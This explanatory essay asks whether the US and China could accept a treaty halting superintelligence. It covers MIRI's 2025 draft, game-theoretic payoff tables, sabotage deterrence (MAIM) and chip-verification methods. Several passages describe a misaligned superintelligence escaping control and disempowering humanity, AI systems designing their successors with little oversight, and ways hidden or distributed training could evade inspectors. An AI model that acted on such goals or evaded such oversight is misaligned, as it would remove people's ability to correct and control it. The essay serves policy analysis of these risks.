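# Could the United States and China accept a treaty to halt superintelligence?

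## What a halt treaty asks, and why acceptance is in doubt

A halt treaty would commit states to stop development towards superintelligence (AI much more capable than humans at all cognitive tasks) until researchers know how to build it safely. Since 2023, several advocacy groups have published draft treaties or detailed plans for one. No government has adopted any of them. The United States and China matter most to their prospects because most frontier AI development happens there.

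The main motive is fear of losing control of AI. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) argue that an AI system's behaviour emerges from an automated process rather than from code developers write line by line, and that nobody can predict with confidence how the system will act in situations unlike its training. A superhuman system with the wrong goals might then permanently disempower humanity. Researchers disagree about how likely this is. In a 2023 survey they cite, 38% of respondents from leading AI conferences saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI came to outperform humans at every task.

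Support for a ban extends well beyond AI researchers. In late 2025 tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it is safe and strong public support for building it. Those who called for a prohibition that autumn included Susan Rice, a former US national security adviser; Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump; and Admiral Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff (Miotti, 2026, *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*).

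### Superintelligence, training computation and AI chips

Treaty drafters have not settled on one definition of superintelligence. Scher and his co-authors mean AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Their institute's earlier text, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, defines it as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. (The Trump administration also uses the word for AI in general, which can make official statements sound more relevant to a ban than they are.) An inspector could not apply either definition to a system that does not exist yet, so the drafters regulate the amount of computation used to make a system, which an inspector can measure.

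Most of that computation happens in training, when computers adjust the billions or trillions of numbers inside a model until it performs well. The unit of computation is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), GPT-4 was the first model to take more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and about 30 models had passed that mark by 2025. Larger training runs tend to produce more capable models, though this is only an observed pattern. Scher and his co-authors estimate that the computation needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year, so a fixed limit permits more capable systems over time.

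Training at this scale runs on specialised AI chips. The usual reference chip is Nvidia's H100, which performs up to 990 trillion operations a second. Running nonstop at full speed, one H100 would need about 32 years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, and a thousand would need about 12 days. Real training runs get less than full speed out of each chip. A developer at the frontier therefore needs thousands of expensive chips in one place or closely linked. Nvidia designs most of these chips, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them, and TSMC depends on machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. Nearly every proposal for enforcing a halt starts from this need for many chips and their narrow supply chain.

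### Why advocates want a treaty and not national laws

A national law could forbid large training runs in one country, but every other country would be free to continue. Scher and his co-authors estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both paused, a developer in a third country would take longer to reach the same point, perhaps a couple of years. These figures are rough, and Scher's team adds that nobody knows how far the frontier was from superintelligence at the time. Still, a unilateral pause has little appeal even for people who fear the technology, because the country that pauses would give up its lead for a delay of about half a year.

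*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) collects further reasons for an international agreement from the research literature. The chip supply chain crosses borders, so checking compliance requires foreign cooperation. Harm from a dangerous system would spread beyond the country that built it. States that compete without an agreement may also neglect safety to keep up.

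Whether a treaty can solve that last problem depends on how each government ranks the possible outcomes. If each would prefer to stop as long as the other does, and continues only because it expects the other to continue, they are in what game theorists call an assurance game. Good information about what the other is doing may then be enough to get both to stop. If each would rather continue even when the other stops, information won't be enough, and a treaty would need rewards or penalties large enough to change the ranking. Advocates generally assume an assurance game. MIRI argues that it is in no one's interest to build superhuman machines that go rogue, although AI also brings real benefits and states do not want to fall behind. A leader who expects the machines to stay under control would rank the outcomes differently, and much of the dispute over acceptance is about how leaders see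 that risk.

Every blueprint still includes a role for national law, because a treaty binds states and companies do most AI training. Miotti wants the United States to prohibit superintelligence at home and negotiate the international ban.

### The main blueprints

The earliest of the four dates from November 2023. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), by Miotti and Akash Wasil, drafts a "Treaty on the Prohibition of Dangerous Artificial Intelligence". Its parties would ban all AI systems above 10²⁴ FLOP, civilian or military, and regulate those above 10²¹. They would also ban human-level AI, however little computation it took. The cap covers possession and use as well as development, so read literally it would have outlawed GPT-4, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier. The parties would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the cap. Enforcement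 is the least developed part of the text. States would report their own large stocks of chips and promise to negotiate an inspection protocol and an international agency later.

*A Narrow Path* (2024), by Miotti, Tolga Bilge, Dave Kasten and James Newport, sets out the plan of ControlAI, a campaigning non-profit that Miotti founded and runs. The plan's central demand is that nobody build superintelligence for 20 years. In the first phase, countries would pass laws and set up institutions to prevent it. In the second, they would add international institutions strong enough to keep geopolitical rivalry from undoing those measures. In the third, scientists would work out how to build transformative AI that stays under human control. One critic objects that the plan assumes independent regulators of a kind that China's political system does not allow.

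The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit, promotes a conditional treaty, which would not halt development immediately. Under the version that Scholefield and colleagues set out in March 2025, developers above a training threshold would have to submit to audits of their models, security and governance. A network of AI safety institutes, the public bodies that test advanced models, could then pause development if it found the risk unacceptable. *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty*, a version for TIME magazine, suggests a possible limit. A developer could proceed after showing that the risk of losing control was below, for example, 0.002% a year, the level accepted for nuclear reactors. It is hard to see how anyone could show this at present, since Scholefield and colleagues themselves report that existing tests cannot certify a system as safe. In 2025 an article in the South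 China Morning Post urged Donald Trump and Xi Jinping to sign a treaty of this kind, and noted that the existing network of institutes left China out.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, published the longest and most demanding draft in November 2025. In it, Scher and colleagues ask the United States and China to lead a coalition that would ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP, track AI chips and forbid some kinds of AI research. The halt would last until researchers had solved alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that this could take decades and that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

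These limits are low by the standards of existing law. The European Union's AI Act presumes that general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP pose a systemic risk, and the Biden administration's 2023 executive order required reports on training runs above 10²⁶. The cap in the 2023 treaty and in MIRI's draft is a tenth of the European figure and a hundredth of the American one. Both texts would ban training above the cap, whereas the European and American rules only added duties.

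Proposals for pacing, which means slowing frontier development by agreement, would require much less than a halt treaty. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes a July 2026 plan for a "verified slowdown" between the United States and China, in which companies in several countries would keep scaling towards superintelligence but take perhaps a decade instead of a year. A government could agree to that and still reject all four blueprints, or at least the three that require a ban from the start. Most officials who have commented have discussed only slowing down in general, so their remarks are indirect evidence of how they would view any particular treaty text.

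### Four meanings of "accept"

Accepting a treaty can mean opening talks on it, signing it, ratifying it, or complying with it for years. Reaching one of these stages is weak evidence that a government will reach the next.

Gewirtz and Sheehan (2026) argue in *How to Make the U.S.-China AI Race Less Dangerous* that the two countries are not ready to slow down but still have plenty to talk about. If they are right, the two governments could discuss a halt treaty without agreeing to one, since talks commit them to very little.

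A government that signs a treaty endorses the agreed text. If the treaty requires ratification, signing does not yet oblige the government to carry out the terms, but under customary law a signatory should not defeat the treaty's purpose in the meantime.

Ratification makes the obligation binding. In the United States, the president can ratify a treaty only if two thirds of the senators present consent, so 34 can block it if all 100 vote. Presidents conclude most international agreements without that vote. Congress can approve an agreement by simple majorities in both houses, as it did in 1972 with the first interim limits on American and Soviet missiles, or the president can make one on executive authority alone. An agreement made on executive authority alone is quick to make but easy for the next president to drop. With any of these routes, a ban on what private companies may train would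 almost certainly also need an ordinary statute with penalties.

In China, the State Council, the central government's cabinet, examines a signed treaty and refers it to the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, a body of about 170 members that meets roughly every two months. If a majority of the Standing Committee approves the treaty, the president ratifies it. The Communist Party leadership controls the outcome, so a Chinese signature on a halt treaty would probably mean that the leadership had already decided to accept it, whereas an American president could sign before the Senate had decided.

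The United States and China do not always ratify the treaties they sign. Both signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in September 1996, but the US Senate voted it down in 1999 and the Standing Committee of China's National People's Congress never approved it. A quarter of a century after signing, neither country had ratified the treaty, though neither had carried out an acknowledged nuclear test explosion in that time. States can evidently show restraint without ratifying a treaty, at least when they lose little by it. Some researchers whom Scholefield and colleagues review consider any AI treaty infeasible in the short to medium term because negotiation and ratification are slow, and would use voluntary standards and codes of conduct instead.

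Compliance is the longest-lasting of the four commitments. The 20-year halt in *A Narrow Path* would span five American presidential terms. Treaties usually allow withdrawal, and presidents have used that right, as George W. Bush did when he took the United States out of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002. The 2023 compute-cap treaty would let a party leave on six months' notice if it judged that extraordinary events had put its supreme interests at risk. A government considering a halt therefore has to consider what future leaders of both countries would do.

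### The doubts and the replies

Acceptance is in doubt for four reasons: race incentives, distrust, industry lobbying and the difficulty of verification. A state that continues while its rival stops may gain a decisive lead, and Salib expects Beijing to refuse any deal that leaves it permanently in second place (*How to Make an AI Deal With China*, 2026). Neither government trusts the other's word, and Wagman argues that restraint is rational only for a side sufficiently confident that the other is constrained too (*The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, 2026). AI companies have a great deal of money to defend. Scher compares Nvidia's stock market value of $4 trillion with the market of about $10 billion for the ozone-destroying chemicals that governments agreed to phase out in the 1980s (*What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, 2025). Inspectors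 could probably find the largest data centres, but small clusters of chips and forbidden research are much harder to detect, so each side might cheat unseen. Salib was writing about pacing and Wagman about a safety pact with agreed warning signs and brakes, not about any of the four blueprints.

Advocates reply that the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated limits on their nuclear weapons, and ways of checking them, while each regarded the other as its main enemy. They also cite the Montreal Protocol of 1987, under which states phased out chemicals that an established industry was still selling. Finally, they argue that a superintelligence that escaped control would kill its builders along with everyone else. Miotti concludes that no country has an interest in anyone, itself included, building one.

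## MIRI's 2025 draft: what each government would give up, and why it might agree

MIRI's draft of November 2025 is the most detailed of the blueprints, so it shows most clearly what each government would give up. Its fifteen articles would stop general-purpose AI from becoming more capable while leaving existing systems in use. Scher and colleagues describe many of its numbers as best guesses that need further study.

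### The terms

Each party would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP within its borders. Developers could further train models that existed before the agreement, but only up to 10²³ FLOP. For a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer would have to report its code and data in advance, use only techniques from an approved list, and get written permission from both an American and a Chinese inspector at the data centre. Runs below 10²² FLOP would need no permission.

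Many models already in use are above the upper limit. DeepSeek-V3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models above 10²⁴ by mid-2025. Companies could keep running these models and selling access to them, but they could not train the next generation. The draft allows exceptions for specialised systems, such as medical or self-driving ones.

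Anyone who owns a group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have 120 days to move it to a declared and monitored site. Running at half their full speed, 16 H100s would need about four years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, so a group small enough to escape monitoring would be poorly suited to training a banned model. Factories could make AI chips only under monitoring.

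Capping computation would not be enough, because algorithms keep improving, sometimes suddenly. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed for a given result by a factor of about seven, equal to roughly two years of ordinary progress. The parties would therefore restrict research on more efficient training methods, on training spread across unmonitored sites, and on the design and manufacture of better AI chips. Each government would have to penalise researchers who broke these rules. Applied work, for example on drug discovery or climate models, would stay legal. Much research falls in between, and one of the drafters conceded in online discussion that the team had no good answers yet about the details. Each government would let a joint technical body decide later which research to forbid, but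 could veto its decisions.

The United States and China would each have a veto throughout the agreement. They would start as the only members of an Executive Council, which acts by consensus. The head of the technical body could tighten a limit in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless both governments agreed to keep it. The veto protects each government from the other, which should make the draft easier to sign, but it also weakens enforcement. Challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits to a suspected site, need the Council's consensus too, so as the text stands either government could block an inspection on its own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which MIRI took as its model here, an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of that convention's council vote to stop it.

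Either government could punish a violation without the other's permission. If a party had credible evidence that anyone, inside or outside the agreement, was working towards superintelligence in breach of the rules, it could take "protective actions". Sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council would normally come first. The party could then sabotage the project with cyberattacks, seize chips or bomb data centres, and the other parties would promise not to retaliate. The treaty's own Council would review each action afterwards, but because it decides by consensus, a government that had launched a strike could presumably block a finding against itself. This may be the hardest article for either government to accept, since each would be agreeing to a possible attack on its own territory. Scher and colleagues reply that states already act this way when they feel threatened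 enough, and that clear rules make the threat of such action more effective and harder to abuse.

A party could withdraw on the same grounds as in the 2023 compute-cap treaty, but with 12 months' notice instead of six. During those months it would have to remove its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment from its territory or make them permanently unusable, so a government that wanted to resume the race would first have to give up the equipment it needed. After withdrawing, it could still face protective actions. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that these conditions go beyond what they could readily find in earlier treaties.

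MIRI does not expect governments to go straight to this text, and Scher's team sketches a path in stages. The United States and China would begin with a joint declaration, including a promise not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals and other critical infrastructure. Next they would open secure channels between senior officials, exchange confidential reports each year on their most consequential AI systems, and warn each other of large training runs. Third, they would negotiate limits and test ways of checking them. The full agreement would come fourth, followed by years of research on safety and, if that succeeded, the careful development of superintelligence. Scher and colleagues call this a hypothetical scenario and not a recommendation. The early steps require little of a government, so it could take them before deciding whether to support a halt.

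### What each government would lose and gain

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Position in AI | Loses the chance to extend its lead, but keeps its stronger existing models | Loses the chance to catch up, but stops falling further behind |
| Chips | Keeps its larger stock, under Chinese as well as American monitoring | Gets easier approval for imported AI chips, but may not develop better ones |
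| Secrets | Lets Chinese inspectors into data centres and Chinese officials interview its researchers | Accepts the same from the United States |
| Control | Shares authority over the world's AI training with Beijing | Gets a veto equal to Washington's |
| Security | No longer faces a Chinese superintelligence, or one that nobody controls | No longer faces an American superintelligence, or one that nobody controls |

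Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the United States would give up its technological lead, that inspections might leak sensitive information, that companies and financial markets would suffer, and that people would miss out on useful AI. They also accept that a government could misuse the new powers to monitor chips and researchers. But they argue that the current path carries a greater risk of authoritarian rule, because whoever built a superintelligence and kept control of it, perhaps fewer than ten people, might gain power that nobody could check.

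MIRI's draft may concede more than it needs to on the American lead. The ban applies to new training, so American companies would keep their better models and their larger stock of chips. The United States would lose the prospect of turning that lead into a decisive advantage. China would be stuck in second place, and Salib expects Beijing to refuse that kind of deal. The restrictions on chip research would also burden China more, because it is trying to build a chip industry that can match foreign ones.

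In return, China might find it easier to buy AI chips. The draft presumes approval for sales between parties, although it is less clear whether Washington would also have to lift its own export controls. Transfers of chipmaking equipment would need the Council's consensus, so the United States could still keep the best machines out of China. China's larger gain would be political, because it would share control of AI training across the whole coalition on equal terms with the United States, which has far more computing power.

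Taiwan is a problem for both governments, because the coalition would have to monitor Taiwan's chip factories, but Beijing does not accept Taiwan as a state that can sign treaties. Scher and colleagues suggest copying an existing arrangement under which Taiwan admits international nuclear inspectors without being a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

### How far ahead the United States is

What each side gives up depends on how it would fare in a race. Scher's team estimated in 2025 that American models led Chinese ones by six months, and the gap seems not to have closed since. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) put the possible Chinese lag at up to nine months that November.

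The gap in computing power is much wider. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images to study one of China's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia. They estimated its power supply from the rooftop cooling equipment and inferred from Huawei's chip sales which chips it probably held. They put its capacity at 81,000 H100-equivalents (90% confidence interval 36,000 to 141,000), about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee and the largest in the world. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, a data entry from the same research group, projects 141,000 for early 2028.

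Two other Chinese data centres may match Horinger or slightly exceed it, but chip production is a better guide to the national gap than a comparison of the largest sites. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei to produce about a twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, which argues for keeping export controls, gives a larger gap, estimating that Huawei would not reach half of Nvidia's output even if it made a hundred times as many AI chips by 2027. The two estimates are too far apart to describe the same quantity at the same time, but both put China well behind. The lead also depends on American policy. The Council on Foreign Relations calculates that exporting three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could make for itself until 2028 or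 2029.

A large American lead means the United States would give up more by halting, and it probably makes a halt more attractive to China. But it gives the United States little protection against cheating. At full speed, the chips at Horinger would reach the draft's limit of 10²⁴ operations in about three and a half hours. A superintelligence would presumably take far more computation than that, but China already has enough chips to exceed the limit many times over if nobody monitors them.

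### When a halt beats a race

An example with invented numbers shows the incentive to race. Each government can either halt or race. If both halt, each gets 0. Winning a race is worth +10, losing it is worth −10, and a catastrophe, such as losing control of a superintelligence, is worth −100 to each side. If both race, each is equally likely to win. Let p be the chance that a race ends in catastrophe, and suppose p is the same whether one side races or both do.

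A government that races while its rival halts will win unless there is a catastrophe, which has probability p. Its average payoff is 10(1 − p) − 100p, which is positive only if p is below 1/11, or about 9%. If both race, each is equally likely to win or lose, so the average payoff is −100p. A government that halts while its rival races gets −10(1 − p) − 100p on average.

| | Average payoff | p = 5% | p = 20% |
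|---|---|---|---|
| Both halt | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| It races, its rival halts | 10(1 − p) − 100p | +4.5 | −12 |
| Both race | −100p | −5 | −20 |
| It halts, its rival races | −10(1 − p) − 100p | −14.5 | −28 |

At p = 5%, the two governments face a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by racing whatever its rival does, since racing yields 4.5 instead of 0 if the rival halts and −5 instead of −14.5 if the rival races. Both therefore race and end up with −5, although both would prefer the 0 from a mutual halt. At p = 20%, they face an assurance game, in which each would rather halt if the other does, because racing against a state that has halted yields −12 instead of 0.

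Racing is still the best reply to a rival that races, because −20 is better than −28. This is true for every value of p below 100%. In this example, the rival's race has already exposed both countries to the danger, so a government that also races adds no further danger and gains a chance of winning.

According to the survival argument, no government wants a superintelligence that would kill its own people. The example suggests that this is not enough. Leaders must also believe that the danger is above the threshold, and each must be confident that the other has stopped, which takes verification. The more dangerous they think a race is, the less confident they need to be. With these payoffs, a government should halt if it puts the chance that its rival will halt above (1 − p)/10p. That is 10% at p = 50%, 40% at p = 20%, and 90% at p = 10%.

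Scher's team argues that even a 10% chance of extinction should be enough to motivate a halt. With the payoffs above, 10% is barely enough, and only if verification is very good. But the result depends heavily on how much worse leaders think extinction would be than losing a race. If they count extinction as a loss of 1,000 instead of 100, the danger threshold falls from 9% to about 1%. At a 10% chance of extinction, a government should then halt even if it thinks there is only a one in ten chance that its rival will.

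Both governments have to be convinced that p is high. If Washington estimates p at 5% and Beijing estimates it at 20%, Washington will race, and Beijing will then do better by racing too.

The example treats the choice as a single decision, whereas real governments choose again every year and can respond to cheating. It omits companies and third countries, and it gives a halt the value 0, although a halt would delay medical and economic benefits that some leaders care about more than the race. Its assumption that each country is equally likely to win is also unrealistic. If the United States thought it had a 70% chance of winning and put p below about 4%, it would prefer an open race to a mutual halt, and would not sign even with perfect verification.

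The result above depends most on the assumption that two racers are no more dangerous than one. *Racing to the precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models how competition creates danger. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and each chooses how much safety to give up for speed. The team with the best combination of skill and haste wins, and the chance of disaster depends on how careful the winner was. The danger tends to rise with the number of teams and with how much they care about beating each other. No team has the option of stopping, so the model does not show whether a halt is stable, but it does suggest that joining a race makes it more dangerous. A large enough increase in danger would change the result above. For example, if one racer alone creates a 20% risk, a government should halt even while the other races if it believes that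 joining would raise the risk above 28%.

Armstrong and his co-authors also found that more information can increase the danger. A team that knows it is slightly behind or slightly ahead has a reason to cut corners, either to catch up or to keep its lead. MIRI's staged path may therefore add to the danger at first, because the two governments would tell each other about their most capable systems before agreeing on any limits. Knowing that a rival has stopped would still support a halt.

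### Rivals with a common enemy

MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) supports the survival argument with historical examples, mainly military alliances between enemies who faced a greater threat. Winston Churchill had opposed communism all his life, but he backed the Soviet Union as soon as Germany invaded it. The Chinese Communists and Nationalists suspended a civil war to fight Japan. The essay also cites the Second World War, which at its peak cost the United States more than 40% of its annual GDP, as evidence that states will bear very large costs once they believe their survival is at stake.

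In both cases the enemy had already invaded. Superintelligence does not exist yet, and each country's own companies would be the ones building it. MIRI acknowledges the objection that the threat is neither clear nor external, but expects it to become clearer with time. Such alliances also last only as long as the threat does. A halt that worked would remove the most visible signs of danger, and leaders who had never seen a near miss might start to wonder why they were still accepting its restrictions.

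MIRI describes as plausible a future in which one government is fairly confident that superintelligence would kill everyone and the other has enough doubt to hesitate. In the payoff example, the hesitant government's doubt is enough for it to agree only if it puts that government above the 9% threshold. Below the threshold, the more worried government would have to offer something extra or make a threat.

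### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose relying on threats. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang was running the data company Scale AI when the paper was published. They argue that a state about to build superintelligence would endanger its rivals whether or not it kept control of the system. Its rivals would therefore sabotage the project, first covertly, then with open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, by bombing data centres. If every government expects this, none has much to gain from racing to build superintelligence. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

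At p = 5%, a government gains 4.5 by racing against a state that has halted. If it expected the threatened sabotage to lower its payoff by more than that, it would prefer to halt too, and the prisoner's dilemma would become an assurance game.

*Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay that MIRI published as its author's own view, argues that MAIM's threat of sabotage would not work well enough. Deterrence needs a red line that the other side can see. Hendrycks has suggested drawing it at fully automated AI research, in which thousands of AI systems design their successors. But automation increases gradually, so it is hard to say when a state has crossed the line, and by then there may be very little time to react. A foreign government would also have to detect the crossing from outside. Hendrycks and his co-authors reply that the threat of sabotage can force a rival to accept inspections. *Refining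 MAIM* calls this circular, because a threat tied to a red line is not credible until someone can monitor the line.

Sabotage might also only delay a project, since developers can restart a damaged training run from a saved copy. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. *Refining MAIM* draws on its author's experience of war games in which the American and Chinese teams regularly sabotaged each other's projects, and both sides carried on at a slower pace. This is thin evidence, as the essay acknowledges, but it is a reason to doubt that the prospect of delays would make a state give up a possible route to world dominance. To deter such a state, its rivals might have to threaten targets that have nothing to do with AI, at a much greater risk of war.

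In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney also question whether governments would have the foresight to act against a rival in time. Defenders of MAIM answer, in AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, that national security officials will understand the stakes, and that intelligence agencies need little excuse to spy on a rival's projects or prepare cyberattacks. They add that even allies would be alarmed by a state that let AI systems design their successors with little human oversight. This is a fair answer on foresight, but it does not address the objection that sabotage only buys time.

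*Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that mutual deterrence would slow both sides down, which is what opponents of a race want. But it warns that if AI projects later became very hard to sabotage covertly, only the threat of missile strikes would be left, and the standoff would become dangerously unstable. To avoid this, MIRI's draft agreement draws the red line much earlier, at chip factories and large data centres, which are easier to see and disable. It keeps sabotage and air strikes in reserve. MIRI and the supporters of MAIM therefore both ultimately rely on the threat of force, but they disagree about which activity should trigger it and whether governments should agree on the rules in advance.

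### Objections to the draft

Some researchers who want to slow AI down, but not stop it, object that MIRI's draft sets out how the halt would begin but includes very little about how it would end. By contrast, the verified slowdown that the AI Futures Project, a research non-profit, proposed in July 2026 aims to delay superintelligence until 2040, Axios reported. The group chose a delay because it thinks people can postpone the technology but not prevent it. Defenders of MIRI's draft reply that the Executive Council could change the rules once researchers had made a credible case for safety, and that people at that time would judge this better than anyone can now. Scher and colleagues do name some possible conditions for ending the halt, including a record over several years of solving alignment problems and a single development project under global monitoring. These conditions are sensible,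 but neither government could predict from them when the halt would end, and either could veto ending it for reasons of its own.

The same critics argue that the draft would slow down the safety research that is supposed to end the halt. More capable AI systems could help with that research, and scientists may need to study such systems directly. The critics would prefer to keep building the most powerful AI that people can reliably control. Scher's team answers that early human-level systems might be neither able nor willing to solve the safety problem, and that more capable ones would be more dangerous to use. Supporters of the halt add that safety researchers could ask the technical body for more computing power when they needed it. The two sides disagree about how capable an AI can become before it is too dangerous to work with, which nobody knows.

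The agreement might also not last. When some critics ran war games of a long halt, it often broke down. Over several decades, one of the governments might change its mind, or new methods might make superintelligence much cheaper to build. Scher and colleagues accept that the agreement might fail, and expect that leaders may one day have to weigh the risk of a secret project against the risk of ending the halt and building superintelligence themselves. They mention stronger safeguards the parties could add, such as switches that would let each government permanently shut down the other's chips. Because such safeguards make the agreement harder to leave, they also make governments more reluctant to sign it.

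The most basic objection is that no great power would accept such terms, because it would give up some of its freedom of action with no easy way to recover it. A drafter who replied to this objection online had little confidence in the particular withdrawal terms and argued that the circumstances around the agreement matter more. If leaders already feared superintelligence, a state outside the coalition would have trouble getting AI chips and might face sabotage, so joining would look better than staying out. That may well be true of smaller countries once the United States and China have signed, but it does not explain why those two would sign, since no coalition would exist until they did.

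Scher and colleagues wrote that in mid-2025 neither government was worried enough to agree to a halt, so MIRI is relying on them to change their minds. It argues that many policies have no political support until they suddenly gain it, and that a near miss, public pressure or a better understanding of the danger could move governments quickly. This is a good reason to have a treaty text ready, but a weak basis for predicting agreement, since the same could be said of proposals that never found support.

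Waiting for an alarming event also conflicts with the draft's design. The draft controls the training of new models but leaves people free to run existing ones, which is safe only if existing models cannot do much to advance AI research themselves. Scher and colleagues judged that this was still true in August 2025. They warned that the longer AI advances before an agreement, the harder it becomes to check what chips are being used for, and that checking might eventually become impossible. An event alarming enough to persuade both governments might come from a system that can already do much to advance AI research. The governments would then need to control the use of AI as well as training, which would require a more intrusive agreement than MIRI's draft.

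## The verification plan: whether each side could detect cheating

Neither Washington nor Beijing would stop training large models on the other's word, so MIRI's draft sets out a sequence of checks. Each government would find the AI chips on its territory and move all but the smallest groups into monitored sites. Inspectors would follow newly made chips from the factory to those sites and check that nobody there was training a banned model. The draft also relies on interviews, whistleblowers and spies to find what the chip counts miss.

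In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) estimated how long each verification method would take to develop, assuming it had to work against a state willing to spend billions of dollars on cheating. They concluded that most methods needed years of research, but that access can often replace technology. An inspector who can enter a data centre and count the chips does not need chips that report their own location. Much of the disagreement over verification is about how much access the two governments would grant.

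### What the 16-chip limit protects

An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at full speed, so 16 of them perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶. A realistic speed for training is 40% of that, or 6.4 × 10¹⁵ operations a second. At that rate, 16 H100s would take about 18 days to reach 10²² FLOP, where the draft starts to require permission, and about five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, where the ban starts.

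The owner of an unmonitored group could therefore pass the lower threshold before anyone noticed. Scher and colleagues accept this because models of that size have so far seemed harmless. To complete a banned run, the owner would have to keep it secret for five years, on chips that typically stay in use for only a few years. They also allow for an owner who uses less precise arithmetic, which doubles an H100's speed, and gets half of the maximum performance out of the chips, which would shorten the run to two years.

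Larger groups are much quicker. The table assumes 40% of full speed and also gives the date by which each size of group would be monitored under MIRI's timetable.

| H100s | Time to 10²² FLOP | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Under monitoring by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 4 minutes | 7 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 42 minutes | 3 days | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 7 hours | 29 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 3 days | 9 months | Day 100 |
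| 16 | 18 days | 5 years | Year 2 |

Inspectors are due at all but the very largest sites before a run that began on the first day could finish. Under the faster assumptions they would have almost no time to spare, because finding the smallest groups and finishing the run would each take two years. The timetable also allows more time than the treaty's deadline of 120 days. Presumably most owners would comply by that deadline, and the police would spend the rest of the two years looking for the others.

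Better algorithms would shrink the margin. If the computation needed for a given capability kept falling by a factor of three each year, then after two years 16 H100s could train a model in about 200 days that would have taken them five years at the start. The coalition could lower the limit to, say, eight chips, but Scher and colleagues already expect groups of fewer than 100 chips to be hard to find.

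Training spread over many sites is a more immediate problem. Developers normally keep their chips together because the chips have to exchange results constantly. Newer methods require less frequent exchanges, so distant sites can train the same model over ordinary internet connections. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) found that the 16-chip limit would not by itself stop a well-funded developer from doing this, and recommended adding a cap on memory, chip tracking and whistleblower programmes. MIRI's draft now counts the memory of a group of chips as well as its speed. *The Closing Window* (2026) considers other responses, such as a lower limit on group size, help from internet providers in spotting suspicious traffic, and more work for intelligence agencies. Each would bring more people and businesses under surveillance. The draft's ban on research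 into distributed training would come late, since researchers have already published a good deal of it.

### Finding the chips that already exist

Owners would have to report any group of chips above the limit, and officials would compare their reports with the sales records of chipmakers, server builders and distributors. Governments could also offer to buy chips, or to house them at a site with subsidised electricity. The other side would spot-check the sales records and use its own satellites. One H100 draws about as much power as an average American home, so a site with hundreds of thousands of them needs as much power as a small city, and transmission lines visible from space. Scher and colleagues suggest that inspectors visit aluminium smelters, which have similar power lines, to check that nobody has converted one into a data centre.

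These methods work well on large sites. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that satellites reliably detect sites above about 10 megawatts, enough for some 10,000 H100s, but might miss smaller ones. Scher and colleagues are unsure whether governments could find a site with 1,000 H100s. AI chips look much like other computers from a distance. Instruments can measure the gases banned under the Montreal Protocol in the air, but AI chips release nothing that could be measured this way.

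Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for verifying an AI agreement, including MIRI's, and concluded that the search for hidden chips would fail first as dangerous models came to need less computing power. Inspectors who are in doubt about a declared site can always cut its power, however low the threshold is. But as hidden sites get smaller, they look more like other buildings, and inspectors have more buildings to search. Two of the eight proposals include no measures for finding hidden chips.

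The best public inventory of AI chips has large gaps. Koopmanschap and Barten cite figures from Epoch AI that put the world total at 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Epoch could trace 15.7 million of them to the company that owned them. It attributed another 1.12 million to China without naming a company, and the rest to smaller firms and unknown owners. It had located the buildings that housed just 15% of the total, but it had looked only for the largest sites. Governments could also demand records that Epoch has never seen, although smuggling makes those records less reliable. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China.

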